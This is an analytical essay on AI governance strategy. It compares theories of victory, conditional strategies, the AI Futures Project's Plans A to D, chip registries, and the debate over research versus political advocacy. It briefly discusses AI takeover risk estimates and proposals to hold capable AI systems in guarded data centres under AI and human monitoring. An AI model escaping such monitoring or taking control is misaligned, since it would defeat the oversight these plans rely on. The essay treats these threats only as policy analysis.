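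The end state has to bring existential risk close to zero, keep it there, and leave humanity free to decide later what it wants. The post suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same $h$ every year, the expected time to failure is $1/h$ years, so an annual risk of 1% gives only 100 years, which isn't enough. An annual risk of 0.1% gives 1,000 years, but the chance of a catastrophe within a century is still $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or nearly 10%. Convergence Analysis thinks nuclear deterrence fails this test because it depends on leaders behaving rationally.

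The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do, which rules out hoping that AI progress stalls. The whole theory should also work in all the plausible scenarios. This may mean having a set of conditional plans, such as one strategy if AI arrives soon and another if it doesn't.

Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates without choosing between them.

| Theory of victory | End state | What has to be true | Main weakness |
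|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | States prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely | States can agree, and can control access to computing power | Anyone who breaks the agreement may gain a decisive advantage |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with it, stops anyone else from building dangerous AI | Its builders can control it and will use it for everyone's benefit | A mistake in its design could be permanent |
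| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | People can tell which technologies favour defence, and governments can steer companies towards them | Profit alone won't lead companies there, and slowing offensive uses may need a treaty |

After 1945, when only the US had nuclear weapons, people made proposals much like the first two. Albert Einstein wanted a world government to control the weapons. Bertrand Russell suggested that the US use its temporary lead to force other countries to disarm, by fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. Neither proposal had succeeded by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

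Under the post's test, a leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. This compares the wrong quantities. If the first system has a 30% chance of pursuing bad goals and a moratorium has a 10% chance of succeeding, the test rejects the leviathan, although it has a 70% chance of being safe. The leviathan does worse only if its chance of pursuing bad goals is higher than the chance that a moratorium *fails*. Even the corrected test treats the two failures as equally bad, but a failed moratorium might leave people able to try something else.

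Convergence Analysis recommends that a funder who can't choose a theory support interventions that serve several of them, such as raising public awareness and strengthening AI governance organisations. If few such interventions exist, it may be better to commit fully to one theory or a small group of compatible theories. One reader proposed a fourth theory, in which a few AI powers get along or deter one another. Another replied that this would last only a few years, because each power would have reason to race for more powerful systems.

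### A strategy for each combination of assumptions

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* applies the conditional approach to three strategies that correspond closely to these theories: Cooperative Development to defensive acceleration, Strategic Advantage to the leviathan, and Global Moratorium to the moratorium. The grid below roughly summarizes its conclusions, with the time until transformative AI across the top.

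| How hard alignment is | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods are enough | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate: methods that are still experimental will be enough | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stricter oversight, or Strategic Advantage for part of the range | Cooperative Development |
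| Very hard: only new approaches could work, if any | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, especially under ten years | Cooperative Development |

None of the cells is based on measurements, though some require less judgement than others. The recommendation to stop when alignment is very hard and AI is close follows almost directly from those two assumptions, if a moratorium is possible. The column for over 20 years depends on the hope that researchers will use the time well and that ordinary regulation will keep up.

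When alignment is easy and time is short, Strategic Advantage is the choice only if dangerous uses of widely available AI are worse than the danger of one government controlling it. People who know the same facts about AI could still disagree about this because they trust governments to different degrees.

The historical evidence is mostly about whether a strategy is possible rather than which cell it belongs in. States have restricted biological weapons and human cloning with some success, which is mildly encouraging for a moratorium. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can concentrate scientific effort and that wartime pressure can override safety. The comparison includes the caveat that these technologies differ from AI in important ways.

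The recommendation can also change as time passes, even if everyone's forecast stays the same. Someone who expected transformative AI in mid-2031 was in the middle column when the comparison came out in December 2024, and is in the left-hand column two years later. If alignment is easy, the grid's recommendation for them changes from Cooperative Development to Strategic Advantage, the strategy that is hardest to reverse. It would be unwise to switch just because the expected date is now less than five years away.

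A critic argued that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium. One of the comparison's writers agreed that uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for one, but said that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome of all if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose their chance to build defences. A funder therefore also needs an estimate of how likely a moratorium is to succeed, which the grid doesn't include.

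### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts the possibilities by who is in charge and how much they care about safety. Marsh's 2025 post describes the four plans the group had been using internally.

| Plan | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China | They agree to slow AI down and verify that both comply |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, spends the lead on alignment research done by AI, and may sabotage rivals |
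| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | They gather computing power now to gain time for alignment later |
| D | Companies, with a leader unconcerned about alignment | They race to superintelligence while a handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh thought Plan A was by far the safest of the four plans, followed by Plan B, but that A was the least likely to happen and C or D the most likely. The post describes existential risk as "at least half as likely" under A as under B, apparently meaning at most half. Its main argument against B is that a race has no good way to end. The US could try to impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned, or provoke a war. It could also make a deal later, but years of hostile chip production would have made that deal harder to verify.

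*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains how the project tests policies. Whoever proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it improves the world. The project thinks many proposals fail at this stage, and that seeing where they fail can help people improve them.

Marsh's discussion of a national "Manhattan Project for AI" shows how this works. Merging the American companies' efforts would end the race between them. But a few officials would then control an extremely powerful technology, and the government managing it is often less competent than the companies it replaced. Nothing in the story would solve alignment unless the project's leaders happened to make it a priority. Problems arise even earlier in the story about preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres. This might give the US a lead it could use to bargain, but it might also prompt China to strengthen its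 defences or attack first.

Two priorities remained. The first was for the US government to understand what AI companies were trying to build. Marsh proposed a two-year joint congressional committee with its own expert staff and the power to hold hearings and demand documents. Marsh also proposed faster ways to bring AI experts into government. The second priority was to prepare for an agreement that the US and China could verify. A first deal might only commit them to share information about their progress and let each other check large data centres, which would restrict neither side much.

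Government awareness is robust only if Marsh's ranking of the plans is right. Officials who grasp how powerful AI could become may decide to race for it, moving the world from Plan C to Plan B. Marsh considers this an improvement, but someone who fears war or dictatorship more than a race between companies would consider it a loss. Marsh acknowledges that more expertise in government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive branch take control of the industry, but sees this as a minor drawback.

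### A chip registry under all four plans

Marsh thinks the US could start a registry of AI chips and their owners without waiting for China. Intelligence agencies could find large data centres from their size and heat, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to get information from American companies.

Under Plan A, the registry is essential. Each side worries that the other has hidden chips, and comparing an American list with a Chinese one would help reveal them. The registry can't show what a declared chip is doing, so Marsh pairs it with the plan to stop data centres from training new models.

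Listing foreign data centres would have mixed effects under Plan B. It would help the US government estimate how long its lead is, and so how long it could pause for safety work without losing that lead. It would also preserve information that a later deal would need. But the list could also be used to choose targets for sabotage, and if the Chinese government suspected this, it would have more reason to hide its chips. Marsh's claim that preparations for a deal have few bad side effects under any of the plans therefore seems too optimistic here.

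Under Plan C, officials could use the registry to see that one company was gathering an unusual share of the world's computing power, but this would help only if they had the authority and the will to act. Under Plan D, the registry would do very little unless a crisis made the government change course. Officials could then start from an existing record instead of spending months tracing chips.

The formula for $\Delta S$ suggests that most of the registry's value would have to come from changing which plan happens. For illustration, suppose the chances of Plans A to D are 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%, and the chances of success under them are 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. If the registry shifts 2 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it raises the overall chance of success by $0.02 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.01$, or one percentage point. To achieve the same gain under Plans C and D without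 changing which plan happens, it would have to raise the chance of success under each by 1.25 percentage points, which a database seems unlikely to do.

The registry is valuable mainly if it makes a deal more likely. Marsh argues that two distrustful governments can accept more kinds of agreement when they can check each other, and that checking gets harder as China builds its own chip industry and the world's stock of chips grows. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can say whether the registry would raise the chance of a deal by 2 percentage points or by a tenth of a point.

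The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also supports a chip registry, but alongside stricter export controls and hardware that disables chips in unauthorised countries. The Fund wants a registry so as to keep chips from unauthorised users, while Marsh wants one to prepare for a deal with China. Support from both makes a registry easier to pass. But China may be less willing to declare its own chips if it sees the registry as part of an effort to deny it chips.

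### From a short list to a full plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its detailed recommendation, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It describes year by year what the US and China should do to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them.

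The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips by checking company records and looking for data centres too large to hide. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. Equipment for continuous monitoring would take another year or two to develop.

In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Developers hold these systems in guarded data centres, where other AI systems and people watch them, and use them for research on alignment and nearly everything else. A summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that the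 economy meanwhile roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

The plan has a deadline because the agreement can't last forever. Arms control treaties often collapse, and chips and algorithms improve until small groups can train dangerous systems. A country might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips. The project calculates that a secret AI program with that much computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

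The project estimated that such a secret effort would have less than a 10% chance of winning and so wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China might sign the agreement mainly to slow the US down, and then cheat anyway. The objection shows that the chance of winning is the wrong test, because a government deciding whether to cheat would also consider how likely it was to be caught and what it would lose if the agreement collapsed.

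The list of proposals has grown since 2025. *AI 2040* comes with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification, covert projects and economics. But most of the new measures belong to Plan A alone, so they don't show that more policies are good under all four plans. In an earlier exchange about Marsh's post, the AI Futures Project said it was looking for a plan that would work whether AI arrived early or late and improved quickly or slowly. A measure can be robust to these differences in how the technology develops and still be useless if the US and China never reach a deal.

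Readers can still test the plan's measures separately. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* singles out the openness that Plan A requires of AI research, because it could let people learn which developments are frightening and stop them. This openness might be useful even without an international deal, although it is harder to get from rivals who are racing each other.

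### Other plans, other tests

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, aims for a different outcome. It starts from the premise that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that alignment research is far too immature. It would therefore prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to solve the critical problems. The US and China would lead, on the assumption that together they could bring other countries in or stop them from becoming a threat. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. According to the paper, the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it now, but the political will doesn't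 yet exist.

Both this treaty and *AI 2040* depend on knowing where the chips are, so a registry serves either. They differ on whether to continue training more capable systems during the agreement. The AI Futures Project also includes a longer delay, Plan S, among its alternatives, and one of its writers said in a discussion with readers that Plan S was a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. So even the AI Futures Project, which wrote the most detailed plan available, isn't sure that it chose the right route.

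That discussion also exposed a weakness in every plan that depends on chips. A reader argued that researchers might discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the US has done with sensitive radar technology. The project replied that Plan A already tries to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, either could use it secretly, and the agreement might not last. But open research would let everyone learn the algorithm at once. If the reader is right about how soon such an algorithm could appear, a chip registry would be much less useful.

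The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used different criteria and found many more acceptable policies. In 2026 it identified 23 measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Each had to focus on serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if that automation never happened. It also could not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create regulators whose powers others were likely to misuse.

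Marsh and IFP used different criteria, so Marsh's much shorter list doesn't mean that the field lost 21 good ideas. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes one of IFP's areas as extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Marsh thought such measures might make a deal less likely. IFP's criteria don't cover whether a measure would make the US less willing to negotiate, so a policy can meet them and still fail Marsh's test. Both lists include technology for verifying agreements and keeping international cooperation possible.

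### What the stories leave out

A detailed scenario can omit the event that matters most. One reader of *AI 2040* found it more thorough than any other scenario they had read, but thought it took too much for granted about politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI the way the safety community does. It also doesn't consider that the US government might take over the AI companies, which could be popular and has some legal basis. The reader argued that the government would see a need for a deal with China only if it were frightened, and that a government frightened enough to make one wouldn't leave superintelligence in private hands.

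That dilemma is probably too simple, because governments often leave dangerous industries in private hands and regulate them strictly. But the omission matters for choosing goals, because a registry that looks harmless when companies run AI could make it much easier for a president to seize their chips. Other readers thought the project had neglected the possibility that AI would stop improving itself, or had underestimated how long it takes to build robots and factories.

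Writers sometimes deliberately leave out a route to success, which prevents readers from comparing it with the others. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered a story in which someone takes a drastic step to stop others from building dangerous AI, but dropped it because they thought it might damage the reputation of effective altruism. A reader objected that such steps needn't be sinister and that people discussed them too little.

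Using several sets of scenarios by different people helps with this. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, developed five futures for the Centre for Future Generations by consulting experts and systematically combining key uncertainties, including one future in which AI's abilities plateau. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the British government developed in 2023 to help its policymakers. Both sets start from what might happen instead of from a success, so they are better for finding weaknesses in a policy than for proposing one.

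Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. Writing out the details is still useful, because a writer who has to say who inspects which data centre will notice problems that are easy to miss in a slogan. But a measure that succeeds in one detailed story may succeed only in that story, so Marsh's practice of comparing four plans is safer than relying on *AI 2040* alone.

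### Weak goals and favourite endings

Goals that help on every route may not help much on any of them. A committee, a database and better-informed officials would all leave the choice between racing and stopping to somebody else. Compare a goal that raises the chance of success by one percentage point under every plan with one that raises it by 12 points under Plan A and lowers it by one point under the others. If $a$ is the chance of Plan A, the second goal is worth

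$$12a - (1-a) = 13a - 1$$

points, which is better than the first if $a$ is above about 15%. Marsh considers Plan A the least likely of the four, but that only means that $a$ is below 25%. A funder could agree with Marsh's ranking and still prefer the bolder goal. The best reply on behalf of modest goals is that they may change which plan happens, as the registry might, though a campaign for a treaty could do that too.

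A more basic objection is that people choose outcomes they already favour and then find that their preferred policies lead there. MIRI has long considered alignment extremely hard, and its plan would stop AI development. IFP wants existing AI to spread quickly, and its criteria exclude measures that would significantly slow that spread. Semafor reported that people who want faster AI progress rejected *AI 2040* because they don't accept that superintelligence is so dangerous, and more detail about inspections won't answer that objection.

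*What does success look like* defends working back from a good future, even though descriptions of one are easy to criticise because they take a position on what is good for people. It argues that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because somebody had a plan, not because people kept avoiding mistakes. Describing the intended outcome explicitly also lets others see which of the writers' values affect the choice of goals, as they can with MIRI's treaty and IFP's criteria.

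A funder can reduce the problem by asking whether a goal still looks good to people who want a different outcome. Chip tracking does well on this test among groups that worry about catastrophe, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the six writers of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, had already commented on drafts of Marsh's post. Chip tracking does worse with people outside those groups. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that one of the most common objections to Plan A was that it would create a "global panopticon". One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the prospect of both governments monitoring all computing at least as frightening as superintelligence.

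Alexander replies by telling of a Washington insider who kept proposing a seemingly obvious form of regulation. People in technology kept answering that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship. This is a fair reply as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. If ordinary computers become sufficient, the same agreement would have to monitor them too, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

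## 2025 to 2026: is clarity still the bottleneck?

Even a goal that helps on every route has no effect until a government or company acts on it. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that the field had plenty of good proposals but far too few people advocating for them.

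He had an obvious stake in the conclusion. The first post was partly an appeal for money, because the field's usual donors had turned down CAIP, which was 30 days from closing and later did close. He learned from the experience how funders treat advocacy, but it also gave him a motive to believe they undervalue it.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe went through the public websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations that support some kind of AI governance in the US. He sorted people by job title, so a "policy analyst" or a "fellow" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided the time of managers and support staff according to what their colleagues did. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

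Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates depends on whom he left out. He excluded government employees, technical alignment researchers, people in field-building and most professors. He also excluded 22 people at Epoch AI, who would raise the ratio to 4.0 if counted as researchers. He left out CAIP's own staff of ten because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Some researchers also brief officials. If they all spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio falls to about 2.8.

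He kept the list private and classified many people after a quick look at their biographies. But only very large errors could bring the ratio close to one, so the imbalance is probably real, at least by job title.

He thinks it is a mistake because research on AI governance changes the future only by making advocates more effective. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, but in a crew of two, both should be building. He ranks work by its distance from a change in AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting it two, commenting on somebody's draft three, and general analysis four. He would put most people on lobbying and perhaps 10% or 20% on drafting.

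Elsewhere in the series he writes the expected value of the field's work as $Q \times P$, where $Q$ is the quality of its ideas and $P$ the power of its advocacy. This formula supports a weaker conclusion than his. Suppose that $R$ researchers produce quality in proportion to $R^a$ and $A$ advocates produce power in proportion to $A^b$. For a fixed number of people, the best split is then

$$\frac{R}{A} = \frac{a}{b}$$

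If both kinds of work respond equally to extra people, the best ratio is one to one. With $a = b = 1$, moving from Green-Lowe's ratio to an even split would raise the product by about 48%. That is a strong case for moving people into advocacy, but advocates should outnumber researchers only if $b$ is larger than $a$. Green-Lowe has one good reason to think it is, because published ideas stay available for years, while lobbyists have to start again with each new set of legislators. However, $Q$ is negative if an idea would do harm, and a stronger campaign for that idea would then do more harm, so the field still has to ask which goals are good.

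### The backlog of policies

Green-Lowe's fifth post lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in enough detail to adopt. One is the Windfall Clause, which Sam Clarke used in 2022 as an example of tactics research. Five years after the clause was proposed, Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the charter amendment a company would need.

The list supports Green-Lowe's complaint, but it also shows how much research remained. He wanted to know how much accident insurance an AI developer should have to carry, and CAIP had never found a satisfactory answer. He also couldn't find concrete estimates of how much it would cost, or how long it would take, to build tracking features into chips.

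An actuary or a chip engineer could answer these questions, unlike the ones Flynn wanted a few exceptionally talented people to untangle in 2017. Sometimes the only way to find an answer is to try to pass a law. When CAIP drafted its own bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new safety office. CAIP asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but doesn't enforce them. The agency had no interest in the job, a fact that a literature review would probably have missed.

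Basic ignorance in Congress was also a bigger obstacle than any gap in the literature. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with at least five offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

CAIP's record doesn't show what it would have achieved with more money. In two years it held over 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills. In his last two posts, Green-Lowe blames funders for employing too many academics and too few people with experience of politics or mainstream philanthropy. After CAIP closed, a former colleague estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, but also reported that several people who knew the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes, such as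 hiring too quickly. One group's failure to raise money can't show whether funders were rejecting advocacy or just that group.

### Three reasons for waiting

Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth post, answers three reasons for putting research first.

One objection is that nobody yet knows which policies would help. Green-Lowe thinks this was fair when the field was new. He thinks the "tentative" support Muehlhauser gave some policies in 2023 is too weak for 2025, because people now understand the central problem. An AI company's executives get much of the profit and prestige from an early release, while the public bears most of the harm if the model is dangerous. Courts rarely make companies pay in full for that harm, since most victims never sue and most suits end in dismissal or a small settlement.

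His remedy is to make a developer get a second opinion before it deploys a model that cost a billion dollars. The opinion could come from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, a lawyer worried about lawsuits, or a safety researcher protected by whistleblower laws.

A second reason for waiting is that the field isn't yet good at lobbying. Green-Lowe answers that people learn to lobby by lobbying, as doctors learn by treating patients. He concedes that a rude or partisan advocate can do harm, but thinks about four hours of training per person solves most of the problem.

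The third is a lack of experienced political staff, which he thinks money can fix. CAIP took a year to hire ten people because its budget was small and uncertain. With more money, it could have paid recruiters about 20% of a new employee's salary and offered the long contracts that people with families and mortgages want.

He also argues that waiting has a serious downside because bills can take years to take effect. Even a bill that already had massive support in May 2025 might not have taken effect until October 2027. If advocates first had to build that support, the date would be closer to 2030. Green-Lowe believes that research is unlikely to settle the question and that the opportunity might disappear, and each of these reduces the value of waiting in the earlier calculation about Flynn's advice.

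One commenter thought many people would find technical research a more plausible bet than lobbying, because if somebody finds a cheap way to align AI, companies will adopt it out of self-interest, and nobody will have to outspend an industry that is raising hundreds of billions of dollars. The commenter found neither the case for research nor the case for lobbying conclusive and wanted the field to pursue both. Green-Lowe replied that he did not object to technical research and was comparing only two kinds of governance work, and the commenter agreed with him.

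### Whether basic rules could do harm

Green-Lowe asks anyone who still doubts that safety rules are good to name a specific harm that might outweigh the benefit, and he considers several such harms himself.

Companies might move abroad to escape the rules, but he points out that they already pay a great deal to stay in places like Silicon Valley, and that their scarce experts may not want to move their families to China. He would weaken the rule if a company credibly threatened to leave.

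A reader thought that investment would move abroad even if companies' offices didn't, since investors could back companies in countries with lighter rules and Microsoft could build its next data centre there. Another reader replied that companies would still have to obey American law to sell to Americans, but investment could still move abroad. Someone also suggested in the comments that American cloud companies might offer Chinese models instead of training their own. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence for a large reduction in the risk of catastrophe. That is a good trade unless losing influence itself raises the risk, for example by making America and China race harder.

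Rules could also go out of date. CAIP's bill would have identified the most powerful models partly by how much computation went into training them, and a new training method could make that measure useless. The bill therefore included an office to revise the thresholds. Green-Lowe adds that an outdated law will still have protected people for a few years, and that AI will probably change faster later, so waiting won't make drafting easier. This is his most convincing answer, because a rule that merely stops working does little harm.

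The last worry is that rules would leave the industry to a few large companies, or to the government. Green-Lowe replies that a company able to spend $1 billion on training can afford $1 million for an audit. To guard against officials favouring established companies, CAIP's bill would have made the agency publish every exemption it granted and given citizens a right to challenge its decisions. Green-Lowe thinks modest rules are very unlikely to lead to nationalisation, since President Truman failed to seize the steel mills in 1952 even though the country was at war.

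He then compares costs and benefits. CAIP estimated that its strict version would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. Green-Lowe values a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth

$$0.001 \times 10^9 \times \$10^6 = \$1\ \text{trillion}$$

On these numbers, the law would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by only about one in a million, so the compliance cost hardly matters. But a law that *increased* the chance by slightly more than that would do more harm than the entire compliance cost. High stakes make it more important to know whether a law raises or lowers the risk, but they don't show which it does.

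Green-Lowe's case is strong for whistleblower protection and independent audits. These measures reveal information and leave a company free to do most of what it did before, so there are few ways they could make a catastrophe more likely. CAIP's full proposal went much further, with licences and emergency powers for the government. It may have been a good bill, but the argument for a second opinion doesn't show that it was. Green-Lowe's claim that a wide range of regulations would all be better than nothing therefore needs a separate defence for the more ambitious ones.

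### A shortage of leverage

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, agreed that the field's main problem was political but doubted that more lobbying of the same kind would solve it. His *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued that the field's early victories depended on conditions that no longer held by 2025. In 2023, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Safety advocates reached the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, early on, and he founded an AI safety institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, and they knew which side the experts were on.

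Advocates then needed some way to make politicians care, and Leicht thought they lacked all the usual ones.

- Voters tell pollsters that they support AI safety rules, but they hardly ever name the subject among their main concerns. A politician gains few votes by acting on it.
- Neither American party had made it part of its platform. Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration and opposed it, while Democrats didn't care enough to promise anything.
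- Congress sometimes passes quiet bipartisan laws on subjects that attract little attention. This works for cheap measures, but many safety proposals are expensive or easy to portray as a gift to China.

Green-Lowe could answer that more advocates would create some of this leverage by building relationships and organising supporters. But Leicht's account still weakens the idea that each extra advocate adds a predictable amount of influence, because a politician who has heard the argument and sees no advantage in acting on it may still not act after hearing it again.

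Leicht also warned against "poisoned" wins. If advocates support a broad state law that later drives away a few start-ups, opponents will blame the safety movement and use the example against it in the next debate. He thought state laws were unlikely to affect how the most advanced AI turned out, so a win there wasn't worth the loss of credibility.

### When a good policy makes a bad campaign

Until then, when people in the field worried about doing harm, they mostly asked whether a policy such as a licence, a pause or an export control would make the world safer. Leicht's warning extends that doubt to tactics. People who agree that a law would be good can still disagree about whether campaigning for it would help.

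An example with invented numbers shows how. A campaign raises the chance that a bill worth 10 units of good will pass by 5 percentage points. It also provokes a backlash that lowers the chance of a later law, worth 100 units, by 1 point. The campaign is worth

$$0.05 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.5$$

Both laws are good, but the campaign does harm. If the backlash would have come anyway, the second term disappears and the campaign is worth 0.5.

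Green-Lowe believes the backlash would usually have come anyway. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one would notice an AI safety bill during the months it spends in Congress. He thinks advocates only reveal the opposition when they introduce a bill, although the timing makes it look as if they caused it.

Readers of his fourth post argued over President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included several ideas from safety advocates. One reader believed that the order alone had turned Republicans against a subject on which they had been fairly neutral. Another thought their opposition was weak, and pointed to Republicans in Congress who were showing interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe blamed the use of an executive order, which needs the support of only one party, and thought advocates should have insisted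 on sponsors from both. The first reader still thought the order had done some good, because it drew attention to safety tests and gave companies a reason to fix problems they would have to report. They could not settle the argument because none of them could say how Republicans would have behaved without the order.

By autumn 2025 some advocates wanted a mass movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives several reasons to expect one to do harm. People join movements for simple demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, but useful demands in AI policy keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. There is no similar count for extinction risk, so leaders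 couldn't easily show members why the demand had to change. Groups with more popular complaints about technology might then take over the movement.

Leicht writes that the field still knows little about which safety policies will eventually be useful, while Green-Lowe thinks it knows enough. If Leicht is right, this lack of strategic clarity limits which kinds of advocacy are safe, and a flexible group of experts can cope with it better than a popular movement can.

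He also feared that organisers would undermine existing support. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opposition mattered because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had paid to build a movement beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the same opposition as manufactured. This is a plausible reading of one vote, but politicians often respond to organised groups too.

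Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports the opposite case. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, think public pressure could force companies and governments to be more careful. They found that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. They also found that moderate groups then won real policy changes. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the research, told Transformer that radical groups can help a cause but can also damage it, especially if they turn violent. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where a few donors fund much of the work.

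Leicht (2025), in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, proposes making the groups more different from one another. Some organisations would do only neutral research and others only advocacy, with some openly conservative and others close to trade unions. A failed campaign would then hurt only the group that ran it. In Maas's terms, this would trade some consensus for coherence. It would also give researchers a reason to stay out of advocacy, while Green-Lowe wanted many of them to move into it. Both proposals could work if those researchers left research entirely, but having researchers lobby one day a week would satisfy neither Leicht nor Green-Lowe.

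### More political will, for what?

By summer 2026, the case for advocacy had new evidence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reuses Green-Lowe's ratio and adds two years of experience with European and international officials. At least a third of the policymakers its author had met in international forums didn't know that serious people saw a large problem.

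The post's best evidence is that people don't use what they already know. In a set of ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, the top company scored 35%, but a company that combined every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59%. The post's other example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from making dangerous viruses. Experts had recommended this for years, and the US government's AI plan mentioned it, but it still wasn't compulsory.

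The DNA screening example passes the test for a binding constraint suggested by development economics. If people widely accept a measure and nothing happens, a lack of clarity can't be holding it back. But DNA screening belongs to biosecurity, where Muehlhauser had already found clearer goals. The example provides little evidence about whether clarity is the bottleneck for export controls or a pause, on which informed people still disagree.

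One reader doubted that current practices would be enough, and the reply was that using them is the way to find out. Outside tests and incident reports would show when existing methods begin to fail, and companies are unlikely to publish such evidence unless the law requires it. This is a strong argument for starting with those measures, because they would also reduce uncertainty about what to do next.

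The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 45% if companies made only small efforts and 19% (revised from 7%) under a strong international agreement. If he is roughly right, political will is extremely valuable. But the estimate only compares two scenarios. It doesn't show how much one more advocate would raise the chance of such an agreement, which is what a funder with $1 million needs to know.

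Another piece of evidence looked weaker after a reader checked it. Only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". But the reader had an AI model review the submissions and found that 108 (7%) raised the loss of human control or something similar. The post's author then reread the relevant ones and counted about ten that discussed extinction or a comparable outcome. Concern about control was therefore much more common than the word search suggested, though the most extreme risks were still rare.

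Advocacy also needs research, as a former corporate lobbyist pointed out in the comments. The post had noted that even ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The lobbyist described an experiment with about 3,500 people that tested eleven possible harms from AI. Job losses were the harm people mentioned first, but reading about them was among the least effective at getting people to act. An advocate who relied on opinion polls might therefore choose the wrong message.

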